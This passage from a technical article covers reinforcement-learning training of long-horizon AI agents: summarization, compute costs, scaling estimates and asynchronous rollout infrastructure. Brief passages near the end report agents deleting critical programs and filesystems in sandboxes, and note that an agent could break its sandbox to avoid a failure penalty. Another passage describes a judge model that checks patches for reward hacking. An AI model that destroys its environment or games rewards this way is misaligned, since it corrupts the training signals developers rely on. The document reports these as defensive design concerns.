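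Most of KLong's improvement came from imitation. Fine-tuning on pieces of recorded attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised the PaperBench score from 38.6 to 55.9. The average attempt grew from 115 turns to 733 and from 1.5 hours to 8.9. Liu and colleagues then applied RL with time limits of two, four and six hours, which raised the score to 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6. Each stage continued from the one before, so part of that rise may come from additional training rather than the longer limits. Stopping attempts early was practical because the rubric gives credit for partial work. With an all-or-nothing test, a 12-hour job stopped after two hours would almost always score zero.

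The model can instead summarize its work and continue from the summary. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used this method in both training and testing. Their 4-billion-parameter model reasons about a mathematics problem, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, and starts another round with only the problem and the summary. They trained it with a budget of 16,000 tokens. At test time, its accuracy on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, rose from 40% with 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% with 512,000.

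This is a 32-fold extension, and Wu and colleagues report that earlier methods usually stopped improving at three to four times the training length. They attribute the difference to what the model sees in each round. Ordinary RL rewards only answers that fit within the training budget, so the model learns to stop near that limit. If it continues past the limit, it is working in conditions it never trained on and tends to repeat itself. With summaries, the thirtieth round looks much like the second. Training also reuses stored summaries as starting points, so the model can practice late rounds without first generating the earlier ones.

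The untrained model also improved with more rounds, so some of the benefit comes from the summaries alone, but the trained model improved much more. Summarizing is harder in agentic tasks than in mathematics because files and servers change as the agent works, so a summary has to describe the current state of the environment correctly as well as the agent's conclusions.

### How one reward reaches both sides of a summary

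Suppose an agent repairs the date bug in 200 turns and summarizes its work after turn 100. It succeeds, while the other three rollouts in its group fail. The trainer can apply the result to the whole rollout as follows:

1. The trainer stores the rollout as two segments. The first contains the task, turns 1 to 100 and the summary. The second contains the task, the same summary and turns 101 to 200.
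2. The hidden tests run once, at the end, and the rollout earns a reward of 1. Compared with three zeros, this gives an advantage of +1.73.
3. The trainer copies +1.73 to both segments.
4. For each token the agent wrote, the trainer computes its probability given what the agent could see at that moment. For a command at turn 150, this means the task, the summary and turns 101 to 149, but not the first 100 turns.
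5. The trainer gives the summary credit in the first segment, where the agent wrote it. In the second segment the summary is input, so the trainer masks it out to avoid counting it twice.
6. The trainer adds up the contributions of both segments and updates the model.

In the notation of the policy gradient, this is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₖ Σₜ A · ∇ log π(aₜ | cₖₜ; θ) ]

where k numbers the segments and cₖₜ is what the agent could see in segment k before it wrote token aₜ. Splitting the rollout loses nothing from the gradient. Writing a summary is an action like any other, and its effect is to change what the agent reads next, so the derivation for an unsplit rollout still applies.

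Small changes to this procedure affect the result. Suppose a group contains one success with two segments and one failure with six. The baseline is 0.5 if the trainer averages over rollouts, but 0.25 if it averages over segments. KLong's formula averages over segments. It also counts actions twice when they fall in the overlap between two segments.

Splitting also leaves the credit assignment problem unsolved. If the agent found the faulty time zone table at turn 80 but left it out of the summary, and the task then failed, training would penalize the search as much as the summary. Self-Credit helps only partly, by adjusting the credit of the turns that a summary cites.

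### When shorter training falls short

The clearest counterexample to horizon generalization comes from imitation learning. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on four-step tasks solved all tasks of that length, 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks.

Accumulated mistakes were only part of the cause. When the researchers gave the model a correct record of all earlier steps and asked only for the next one, its accuracy after the fourth step was 68.8% on eight-step tasks and 50.4% on 16-step tasks. At 68.8% per step, the chance of getting the last four steps of an eight-step task right is 22%, close to the observed completion rate of 25%. The model had not learned what to do in later, more crowded situations. Training at the target length improved the results, but longer tasks also involved more and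 larger files and documents, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps.

This result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results. A model that imitates four-step examples is never trained on its own mistakes or on a fifth step, while an RL agent explores situations outside any set of examples. The tasks may also differ in how much the later steps resemble the earlier ones. Still, the result shows that a perfect score on short tasks is poor evidence that a model can handle long ones.

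Training on longer examples also has drawbacks. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares models trained with different trajectory lengths, probably by imitation, since the method selects recorded attempts. On one simple terminal task, the model trained at 8,000 tokens succeeded in five of eight attempts and took 13 turns on average, while the model trained at 16,000 succeeded in three of eight and took 23. In failed attempts at another simple task, the second model often wrote a working script, then broke it while trying to fix a minor formatting issue. Eight attempts are too few to establish a difference in success rates, but the second model's successful runs also tended to be longer across all tasks. Its tendency to keep working did help on tasks that required recovering from errors.

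There is also a mathematical limit to what shortening can preserve. Suppose a file that the agent reads at turn 1 shows whether a server is in Tokyo or London, with equal probability, and at turn 150 the agent must set the matching time zone. An agent that can still see the file can always choose correctly. If the summary leaves out the location, no amount of training can raise the success rate above 50%. In general,

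best success rate with a summary ≤ best success rate with the full record

because an agent with the full record could always write the same summary and ignore everything else. The two are equal if the summary keeps everything that affects later decisions.

Other ways of shortening a task have similar problems. If an agent sends two commands as one macro action, the second can't depend on the output of the first. Suppose a database update fails half the time, and a failure requires a different second command. An agent that must choose both commands in advance can succeed only half the time. Rewards for short segments can also leave out later consequences. Two patches may both pass the tests at turn 50 even though one makes a later feature impossible. Training that stops at turn 50 gives both patches the same reward, so it can't teach the agent which to prefer.

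These limits apply to the best possible agent, and real agents are often far from it. Nong and colleagues' search agent answered more questions correctly when it could see fewer old search results, because they distracted it more than they helped. But the agent did lose information on long searches. The window had removed evidence for the answer in 32 test runs with more than 40 tool calls, and in 11 of them the agent had not recorded that evidence in its reasoning. The window had also removed evidence in 23 shorter runs, but the agent had recorded it every time.

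## Working out the cost in tokens, machines and time

Shorter episodes save compute, but deciding whether the saving is worth the risks requires knowing what full-length attempts cost. A rough estimate for one task needs only four numbers:

cost per task = tokens per rollout × price per token × rollouts per group × number of uses

### Two estimates for one task

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated the compute cost of an RL task for Mechanize. In their experience, attempts at advanced tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens in August 2025, and they expected the average to reach 500,000 within a year. At 500,000 tokens and $15 per million tokens, one rollout costs $7.50 and a group of 64 costs $480. If a developer uses the task five times across research and production runs, the total is $2,400.

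Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gave a lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 per task, assuming 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. Mechanize's figure of 320 rollouts is within Greenblatt's range, so the two estimates differ mainly in the price of a rollout. Greenblatt expected companies to train on many smaller tasks that use fewer tokens, and thought API prices (what developers charge customers for using a model) could easily be three times the cost of the compute. For the hardest software tasks alone, Greenblatt thought the gap between the two estimates would be smaller.

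The $15 was the API price of output from xAI's Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues treat it as an opportunity cost, since a GPU that is generating training data can't serve paying customers. That makes sense for a company with enough customers to fill its machines, but the cost of running the machines, which can be much lower, is a better guide for a company with spare capacity. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, a page of hardware benchmarks, puts the cost of serving a large open model on Nvidia's GB300 GPUs at $0.06 to $0.67 per million tokens, depending on speed. The test requests had about eight input tokens for each output token. Even if the whole cost is assigned to the output tokens, they cost about $0.50 to $6 per million. With Mechanize's other assumptions, a task would then cost roughly $90 to $1,000, which is within Greenblatt's range.

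The number of rollouts per task can vary as much as the price. Mechanize assumes one group per task in each run, but CANOPY's model attempted each of its 90 tasks 2,880 times in a single run. At $7.50 per attempt, that would cost $21,600 per task.

### Checking the estimates against Beam

Beam's training lets us check the cost without relying on token prices. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for about four weeks of RL and generated over 100 million rollouts. If all the GPUs were in use throughout, that is about 7 million GPU-hours, or roughly four GPU-minutes per rollout. SemiAnalysis estimates that a large cloud company that owns its GB300s spends $2.31 an hour on each one. At that rate, the RL run cost about $16 million, or 16 cents per rollout. A company that rents its GPUs would pay more.

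The $16 million comes to about $16 per task across the pool of nearly a million tasks. That is near the bottom of Greenblatt's range and far below what vendors usually charge per task.

However, this average includes mathematics questions as well as long agentic tasks. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, and about 2% took longer than an hour. In about one in five updates, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours. A 12-minute rollout can use only four minutes of GPU time because each GPU works on many rollouts at once. If GPU time rises in proportion to running time, a six-hour rollout uses about two GPU-hours and costs about $5. At 320 attempts, such a task would cost about $1,600. Mechanize's figure is therefore plausible for the longest tasks but far too high for the average one.

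The four minutes also include the GPU time spent updating the model. At full capacity, 8,576 GPUs generated rollouts and 1,920 did the training. The 100 million rollouts include preliminary experiments and a later stage that merged two specialized models. Counting only the 80 million or so from the main training jobs raises the average to about five GPU-minutes. Beam takes fairly little compute to run, since it uses only 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token.

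### What a simple token count leaves out

An agent's model processes its history again at every turn. Providers reduce the cost with a cache, which stores the model's internal results for text it has already processed. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) adds up the bill over turns, using the prices of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet:

cost = Σₜ ($0.30 × cached input + $3 × new input + $15 × output) per million tokens

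Suppose each turn of a software repair adds 2,000 tokens, of which the agent writes 500 and its tools return 1,500. The costs are then:

| Turns | Rereading the history | New input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2.97 | $0.45 | $0.75 | $4.17 |
| 200 | $11.94 | $0.90 | $1.50 | $14.34 |
| 400 | $47.88 | $1.80 | $3.00 | $52.68 |

Doubling the number of turns more than triples the cost, because each turn also has on average twice as much history to reread. Mechanize's method, which charges for each token in the transcript once, at $15 per million, would put the cost of the 200-turn repair at $6. Replacing the first 100 turns with a short summary would reduce the cost from $14.34 to a little over $8, as would running two commands per turn when neither depends on the other's result.

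Measurements of real agents show the same pattern. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that among runs with similar context sizes, those with more tool calls cost 1.6 to 26 times as much. In *TurnCost* (2026), the number of turns explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of the cost of coding runs, while the average size of tool outputs explained 4%. The cache supplied 98.6% of input tokens, so an estimate using the full price for all of them would be about seven times too high.

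Caching saves the energy of processing old text again, but the model still has to read the stored results as it writes. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) uses data from GitHub's coding agent, whose median request has 68,000 tokens of context, 63,000 of them already cached, and produces 247 tokens. The paper estimates that writing this output takes 13 times as much energy as it would without the old text.

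Training also makes caches less useful, because results computed with the old weights don't match the new weights. After each update to Beam, the system recomputed a rollout's whole history at its next turn. Five updates during the 200-turn repair would mean recomputing about a million tokens, which would add another $3 at the price of new input. Reflection reports that more than 94% of input came from the cache, yet for much of the run the model processed more new input tokens than it generated.

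Token prices also exclude the cost of sandboxes, the isolated machines in which agents run their commands. A sandbox has to keep its files and processes while the model generates tokens, so the developer pays for it even when it's idle. At $0.20 an hour per sandbox, 320 six-hour rollouts add $384 to the cost of a task. The GPUs can be idle too. In three training campaigns that *Sandman* (2026) describes, the machines that update the model spent 65% to 78% of their time waiting for data. Starting sandboxes caused very little of that wait. Running the tests accounted for 8% to 11% of the machines' time with one test suite and 38% with two. If a fifth of a company's GPUs update the model and they wait 70% of the time, 14% of its GPU spending goes to idle GPUs.

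Some of the work is also lost. Reflection discarded rollouts that passed a deadline, after they had already run for a long time. If 2% of rollouts reach a six-hour deadline and the rest take 15 minutes on average, the discarded ones account for a third of all running time. Hardware faults also destroy work. One large fault during Beam's RL training destroyed about 7% of the groups in a batch. During pretraining (the earlier stage, when a model learns to predict text), a typical restart lost about an hour. At $2.31 per GPU-hour, an hour on the 6,144 pretraining GPUs costs about $14,000.

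### When every update has to wait

Even a developer with unlimited money has to wait for episodes to finish. If each update needs the result of a six-hour episode before the next batch can start, 1,000 updates take 6,000 hours, or 250 days. With week-long episodes, they take about 19 years. More GPUs would allow more rollouts per update but wouldn't shorten any of them.

The number of updates varies greatly between training runs. CANOPY needed only 90, which would take about 23 days with six-hour episodes and 21 months with week-long ones. A chart in *Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026), a talk by the founders of the RL company General Reasoning, shows about 10,000 training steps for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. With six-hour episodes, these would take almost seven years.

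Generating tokens faster shortens episodes but makes each token more expensive. In SemiAnalysis's data, going from 64 to 157 tokens per second for each user makes a token on a GB300 about 11 times as expensive. At the higher speed, a six-hour episode spent entirely on generating text would take about two and a half hours, and 1,000 updates would take 102 days. Time spent compiling code or running tests would stay the same.

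Asynchronous training removes much of the wait, but not for arbitrarily long episodes. Taylor and Taylor say their training normally tolerates data up to eight updates old. Under that limit, training can make only about eight updates during a week-long episode, so 1,000 updates would take about 2.4 years. They suggest updating from a value model's predictions before an episode ends, though training would then depend on how accurate those predictions are.

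### How much a model can learn from one reward

Long rollouts may also provide little information for the compute they use, as Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model predicts each token of a text and is then shown the correct one. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, but late in training the model can already predict much of the text, so each token provides perhaps 3 bits. A pass-fail reward provides at most 1 bit for an entire rollout. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a reasoning problem that takes 10,000 tokens, and at most 0.000001 for an agentic task that takes a million.

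Dwarkesh Patel refined the argument by pointing out that the information in a reward depends on the success rate, p. A failure on a task that the agent almost always fails is no surprise, so the model can learn little from it. On average, one pass-fail result provides

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. Being shown an answer that the model would have given with probability p provides −log₂ p bits. The two compare as follows:

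| Success rate | Pass-fail reward | Seeing the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 4.3 bits |
| 0.7% | 0.06 bits | 7.2 bits |

The last row is for the 500-step task, where each attempt uses about a million tokens. Patel adds that raising the success rate from 0.001% to 0.01% may take as much compute as raising it from 1% to 10%. If so, unless the model starts out fairly competent, most of training could take place at success rates so low that rewards provide almost no information.

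Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits on what a model can learn and that they treat all bits as equally useful. Much of the information in pretraining is about details such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, whereas information about success at a task is nearly always relevant to that task. Partial rewards can also provide more than one bit per rollout.

There is good evidence that a few bits can be valuable. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems by changing only 13 numbers (26 bytes). Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, compared with 83% for supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers. The researchers argue that fine-tuning makes a model absorb every detail of an example, while a reward separates the relevant details from the rest. However, they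 note that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Adjusting 13 numbers probably brought out an ability the model already had, and learning to manage an unfamiliar week-long project may require much more information.

### Ord's scaling estimate

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) also estimates how quickly the returns to RL diminish. It uses two charts OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. One chart varied the compute used for RL training, and the other varied the compute the model used to answer. By Ord's reading, each covers about a 100-fold increase, which raised the score from about 20% to 80% for answering but only from about 33% to 66% for training. Because the slope for RL is about half as steep, RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so matching a 100-fold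 increase in answering compute would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart for o3 roughly fits this, with scores rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

Companies could nevertheless scale up RL at first without adding much to their total training compute, because they were using so little RL. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times as much RL raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, ten times as much RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in October 2025 that leading companies were close to that point.

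Beam's RL campaign already took more machine time than its pretraining, at about 7 million GPU-hours compared with 3.2 million. Another tenfold increase in RL would multiply the combined total by about seven. GPU-hours are a crude measure, though, since a GPU may do more useful arithmetic per hour in pretraining than in RL.

Low information per token doesn't by itself explain the shallow slope. Suppose a score rises with the logarithm of compute, C, and RL needs k times as much compute as a more efficient method:

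score = a + b log(C / k) = (a − b log k) + b log C

The factor k lowers the whole line but leaves its slope, b, unchanged. For the slope to fall, RL has to become less efficient as training continues. When a reader raised this objection, Ord agreed and suggested that lengthening episodes could be part of the explanation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses lengthened roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If scores rise with the logarithm of the number of steps, the slope falls by half. Anyone who moves to longer tasks as an agent improves could face this problem, though keeping episodes short would avoid it.

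Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of RL's benefit comes from letting models make good use of longer outputs, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. RL methods have also probably improved since o1 and o3, when RL took so little of the budget that OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. In one comparison Epoch AI cites, a newer recipe called ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although at much smaller scale. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability level falls roughly 5- to 10-fold each year, so long outputs may not stay expensive. Ord's figure is best read as a rough description of OpenAI's early reasoning models on one kind of mathematics problem.

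### Newer measurements

Later experiments make RL's returns look more predictable, within limits. Devvrit and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, developed ScaleRL and used smaller runs to predict the performance of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. They fit an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If the score starts at 20%, the ceiling is 80% and B is 1, the model scores 50% at C_mid, about 75% with ten times as much compute, and about 79% with a hundred times as much.

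Near the middle, this curve is almost a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a developer who has only reached that part can't easily tell where the ceiling is. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a straight line, which has no ceiling, and finds that both fit existing results very well. On mathematics, predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting. They were less reliable on coding and planning, which are closer to agentic work.

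Reflection reports that Beam kept improving with more RL compute, "with no sign of a plateau." On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, the model's score rose from 35% to 41% over the last fifth of the run. This is useful evidence because the campaign used about 70 times as many GPU-hours as ScaleRL's largest run. But Reflection changed the mixture of tasks five times and introduced harder software tasks during that last fifth, so the gain can't be attributed to compute alone. The lack of a plateau is also compatible with Ord's argument that scores keep rising but each further gain requires multiplying the compute again.

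Developers also have to scale data, not just compute. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that developers need to count tasks, environments and trajectories separately to predict the results of spending on data. A million rollouts of 90 tasks may cost the same as a million rollouts of 100,000 tasks, but a model may learn very different amounts from them. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law holds for arbitrary RL environments. A developer therefore can't safely budget for six-hour tasks using a curve fitted to mathematics problems, and would need pilot runs on the long tasks themselves.

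## Running episodes of very different lengths side by side

Beam's median rollout took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2% of rollouts took over an hour, and one update in five included a rollout of more than six hours. In synchronous training, the trainer waits for every rollout in a batch to finish before it updates the model, so these long rollouts leave most of the hardware idle.

Suppose a batch has 100 rollouts, each in its own slot on the machines. If 98 take 12 minutes, one takes 90 minutes and one takes six hours, they use about 27 slot-hours. But the batch occupies all 100 slots for six hours, so more than 95% of the capacity is idle. If the longest rollout took 90 minutes instead of six hours, about 85% would still be idle.

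Larger batches make this worse because they are more likely to contain an extreme rollout. If each update uses 4,000 rollouts and one rollout in 18,000 takes six hours, a fifth of the updates will be delayed. Over 1,000 updates, those delays alone would add up to at least 50 days, while Beam's whole RL campaign took about four weeks.

Stragglers are also a problem in ordinary synchronous training. *Seer* (2025) reports that the last phase of a batch, when only the longest responses are still running, can take nearly half of the rollout time. According to the same paper, many practitioners still prefer synchronous training because it converges best and keeps rewards stable.

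### One long rollout in an asynchronous system

Asynchronous training usually puts generation and training on separate machines that run at the same time. The trainer takes whichever groups are complete, so a slow tool delays only the group waiting for it, as *MOLT* (2026) explains.

Suppose an attempt at the date bug takes 200 turns of one minute each, and the trainer updates the model every 20 minutes, with the first update ten minutes into the attempt. In a system like Reflection's, a control service must first admit the attempt. It limits how many attempts are in progress and admits fewer when the trainer falls behind. A gateway then creates a sandbox in one of more than 20 clusters, and a router assigns the attempt to the GPU with the fewest active requests. Later turns go to the same GPU because its memory holds the cached history.

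*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes three rules for admitting new tasks. Adding a full batch after each update made the training metrics oscillate severely. Starting a new task only after a whole group had finished caused stalls whenever the group contained a slow rollout. DeepSeek settled on counting completed rollouts from any group, so with groups of eight, any eight completions make room for a new task.

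Once admitted, the agent alternates between generating tokens on the GPU and running commands in its sandbox. The system labels each token with the version of the model that generated it. While a command runs, the GPU can work on other rollouts, but many systems keep the waiting rollout's slot reserved. In *VenusRL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a software engineering workload in which each worker had 64 slots but was generating text for only about 49 rollouts on average.

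Ten minutes into the rollout, the trainer publishes new weights. The serving machines copy them directly from the trainer's memory, pause briefly to verify them, and continue the same rollout with the updated model. Ten updates arrive during the rollout, so eleven versions of the model each generate part of it.

When the agent submits its patch, the system runs the hidden tests. If they pass, a judge model checks the patch for reward hacking. If the judge service keeps failing, the system can count the rollout as a failure so that an unchecked pass never earns a reward.

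The result then waits in a buffer until enough of its group has finished. If 2% of rollouts take over an hour and durations are independent, 28% of groups of 16 contain at least one of them, and the faster rollouts in those groups go stale while they wait. The real share is probably lower, since rollouts of the same task tend to have similar lengths. Even so, Reflection found that differences between rollouts in the same group were the largest source of staleness. Its tokens were on average five versions old when the trainer used them. This staleness creates statistical problems that the trainer has to correct.

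Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the wait by using one rollout per task. A value model replaces the group's baseline, so each rollout can go to the trainer as soon as it finishes. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 29.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 27.0% for GRPO with the same correction for old data. The drawback is that the value model needs two updates for every update to the agent.

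### What happens to the cache when the weights change

Cached results no longer match the model after an update, and training systems deal with the mismatch in different ways.

Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the strictest solution. When new weights arrive, the system pauses generation to recompute the cache of every unfinished rollout. *Motif 3* (2026) and DeepSeek-AI describe systems that keep the old cache. This saves time, but the new model continues from results that an older model computed. The mismatch is probably small after one update, but it could build up over ten updates. Reflection compromises by keeping the old cache until the current turn ends and recomputing the history at the start of the next one.

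Recomputation helps explain why Beam's machines had so much new input to process even though more than 94% of input came from the cache. If each turn of the 200-turn repair adds 2,000 tokens, the model receives about 40 million tokens of input over the whole attempt, most of it the same history again and again. The tools contribute 300,000 new tokens. Recomputing the history after each of ten updates adds about 2 million more:

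(2,000,000 + 300,000) / 40,000,000 ≈ 6%

The cache-hit rate is therefore 94%, but the agent writes only 100,000 tokens, at 500 per turn. It processes 23 times as many new input tokens as it writes.

A model processes input much faster than it writes, because it can handle many input tokens at once but writes one token at a time. In one interval of software engineering rollouts in *PEARL* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), input made up 97% of the tokens but only 26% of the time, so each input token took about an eightieth as long as an output token. But whenever new input arrived, it interrupted the writing of other rollouts on the same GPU. Reflection reduced these interruptions by processing input from different rollouts in coordinated waves.

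Another option is to process input and write output on separate GPUs. Zhu and colleagues found that the best split was 9.7% faster than sharing GPUs when the batch had 32 rollouts, but 6.1% slower when it had 96. Separate GPUs have to transfer the cache between them, and either set can become the bottleneck, so the best arrangement depends on the workload.

Limited memory causes further recomputation. In the workload that Zhang and colleagues profiled for VenusRL, the cache stayed nearly full while its hit rate fell sharply. Rollouts waiting for tools lost their cached histories to other rollouts and had to recompute them when they resumed. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) presents a scheduler that pauses a long rollout when it outgrows its machine and resumes it on one with more room. One rollout of about 16,000 tokens was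 active for less than half of its lifetime but progressed quickly during that time.

### Discarding, continuing or salvaging long rollouts

The simplest way to deal with a straggling rollout is to stop it. Reflection set task-specific deadlines and discarded rollouts that missed them, but counted rollouts that ran out of tokens as failures. This distinction makes sense because an agent controls how much it writes but not how busy the servers are.

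Deadlines can also remove the most useful data. Suppose four of eight attempts at a task fail quickly, and the other four would succeed with another hour. If the trainer discards the slow ones, only failures remain and the model learns nothing from the task. In *DORA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that dropping long rollouts distorts the comparisons within groups of attempts and loses some of the most valuable examples.

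A strict age limit has a similar effect. *Motif 3* describes a system that discards rollouts more than one update old. If age counts from the first token and updates happen every 20 minutes, this would exclude any rollout longer than about 40 minutes.

A system can keep long rollouts by continuing them with the new weights after an update. DeepSeek-AI alternates between generation and training on the same GPUs. When enough data is ready, every unfinished rollout stops at its current token, then resumes from its saved state after the update. Hu and colleagues object that continuing under new weights forces the system to reprocess the history, but a system that keeps the old cache avoids this. They also object that a rollout generated by several versions of the model departs from the standard theory and may be of lower quality, and this objection applies even when the system keeps the cache.

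In their system, each rollout finishes under the version that started it, while new rollouts use newer versions. The cache therefore stays valid, and the system can copy it between machines running the same version. In production, generation was up to 6.2 times as fast as with synchronous training. However, the system keeps only a limited number of versions and can't delete the oldest until all its rollouts finish. With room for four versions, the 200-minute repair would stop training after 70 minutes, and training would resume more than two hours later. The approach seems better suited to long reasoning than to tasks that take hours.

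Upstage's system can train on the recent part of a long rollout. It counts a token as fresh if the model has had no more than a set number of updates since generating it. If the share of fresh tokens is high enough, the trainer uses the rollout but ignores its stale tokens in the update. Otherwise, it drops the whole rollout.

Suppose the limit is four updates and at least 40% of tokens must be fresh. In the 200-turn repair, the last 90 turns are fresh, which is 45% of the tokens if the agent writes the same amount each turn. The trainer keeps the rollout but does not train on the first 110 turns. If the minimum were 50%, it would discard the whole rollout.

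Salvage saves data that took a lot of compute to generate, but it always masks the beginning of the rollout. If the agent misread the user's complaint at turn 6, training on this rollout can't discourage that mistake because the turn is masked. An agent trained mostly on salvaged rollouts could therefore improve only at the later parts of long tasks.

| Approach | What the trainer uses from a long rollout | Main drawback |
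|---|---|---|
| Discard after a deadline | Nothing | Loses slow successes |
| Continue with new weights | All of it | Mixes model versions |
| Finish with the original weights | All of it | Can halt training |
| Salvage fresh tokens | The last part | Ignores early decisions |

For tasks that take hours, continuing with new weights seems the most practical default, with generous deadlines for attempts that are stuck.

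### Short rollouts finish first

Asynchronous training is also biased toward short rollouts when it starts. If a developer launches 1,000 rollouts with Beam's durations and trains on the first 500 to finish, the first batch is ready after about 12 minutes and contains no rollout longer than the median. Upstage warns that the model may then learn false connections between length and reward. For example, if the short rollouts are mostly attempts at easy tasks, they can appear to have succeeded because they were short.

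Upstage's system therefore generates several batches of rollouts before the first update. It sorts the waiting rollouts by length, divides them into bins and draws from every bin, so each batch contains both short and long rollouts. Within a bin, it takes the stalest rollout first, before it becomes too old to use. DeepSeek-AI instead discards some of the short rollouts that finish early and can limit how many rollouts from each dataset run at once.

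Discarding short rollouts wastes fairly little compute, while generating rollouts in advance delays the first update. Neither method can supply a six-hour rollout in the first hour, so the longest tasks will be missing at first unless the trainer waits for them. The bias can also return after a restart, when the buffer has to fill again.

Scheduling can have a similar effect throughout training. VenusRL predicts how much of each rollout is left to generate and prioritizes the groups most likely to complete the next batch. Zhang and colleagues report that training ran 1.07 to 3.26 times as fast as with Slime, a widely used RL framework. A rule like this could keep postponing the longest groups, so developers should check that those groups still reach the trainer.

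### Crashes and lost work

A crashed sandbox can look like a failed attempt. Training on such false failures can do serious damage, as the silent server faults in CANOPY's early runs showed. Upstage records a reason for every failure and excludes rollouts that failed because of the infrastructure. If more than half of a group remains, it duplicates some valid rollouts to restore the group's size; otherwise, it discards the group.

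Agents also cause crashes. DeepSeek-AI found that agents deleted critical programs, broke system files and removed the whole filesystem. DeepSeek-AI counts a crash caused by the agent as a failure. If the trainer excluded rollouts with these crashes, an agent that was about to fail could avoid the penalty by breaking its sandbox.

When a test times out, it isn't always obvious whether the agent wrote slow code or other sandboxes were using the same processor. DeepSeek-AI runs more than 2,500 sandboxes on one physical machine and gives time-sensitive tests priority so that background work doesn't distort them. Crowding sandboxes together saves a lot of money because they often use far less memory than developers reserve for them. Zhang and colleagues found average memory use of about 8% on one production machine. VenusRL cut environment costs by up to 89% by packing sandboxes more tightly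 and letting attempts at the same task share identical memory.

Hardware faults are more likely to interrupt long rollouts than short ones. If each rollout faced an average of one fault per 100 hours of running time, a 12-minute rollout would have a 0.2% chance of interruption, a six-hour rollout 6%, and a week-long rollout 81%. When a serving machine failed during Beam's training, Reflection restarted that machine's unfinished rollouts from the original prompt. A rollout could therefore lose hours of work, and faults removed long rollouts from the data more often than short ones.

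DeepSeek-AI saves the model's state at every token and can suspend a rollout with its full state when another job needs the GPUs. A system has to restore the model's history and the sandbox to the same moment to resume a long rollout safely. Otherwise the history might include an edit that is missing from the file.

When the trainer fails, Reflection restarts the whole job from a checkpoint, which contains the model, the optimizer's state and the position in the data. During RL, it saved a 14.5-terabyte checkpoint every two updates, compared with every 250 in pretraining, so a trainer failure lost at most two updates of training. A failure could also lose rollouts and batches prepared since the checkpoint.

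Beam's RL run had 99 recorded failures over about four weeks, or three to four a day, and 89 of them needed no human intervention. About 16% were trainer failures. The system could replace a failed serving machine without stopping the trainer, which was important because serving machines accounted for about 80% of the job's resources.

### Dividing the machines

Beam's RL run used between 3.9 and 5.4 generation GPUs for each training GPU, and Reflection resized the trainer during the run. The right ratio depends on the mix of tasks, because longer tasks need more generation per update.

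Adding rollout GPUs has limited benefits. Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on software engineering tasks with 8 GPUs for training and up to 32 for rollouts. Even with 32 rollout GPUs, rollouts took 81.8% of the running time. Doubling the rollout GPUs from 16 to 32 reduced rollout time by 19.2%, with 10.3 percentage points coming from the first 8 added GPUs and 8.9 from the next 8.

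Each generation machine needs its own copy of the model and has to read the weights for every token it generates. When a machine handles many rollouts at once, they share each reading, so spreading the same rollouts over more machines means fewer rollouts per reading. Zhu and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited machines, each handling one rollout, generation would take about 216 seconds and training about 164. The generation figure is optimistic because it uses the average rollout duration rather than the longest.

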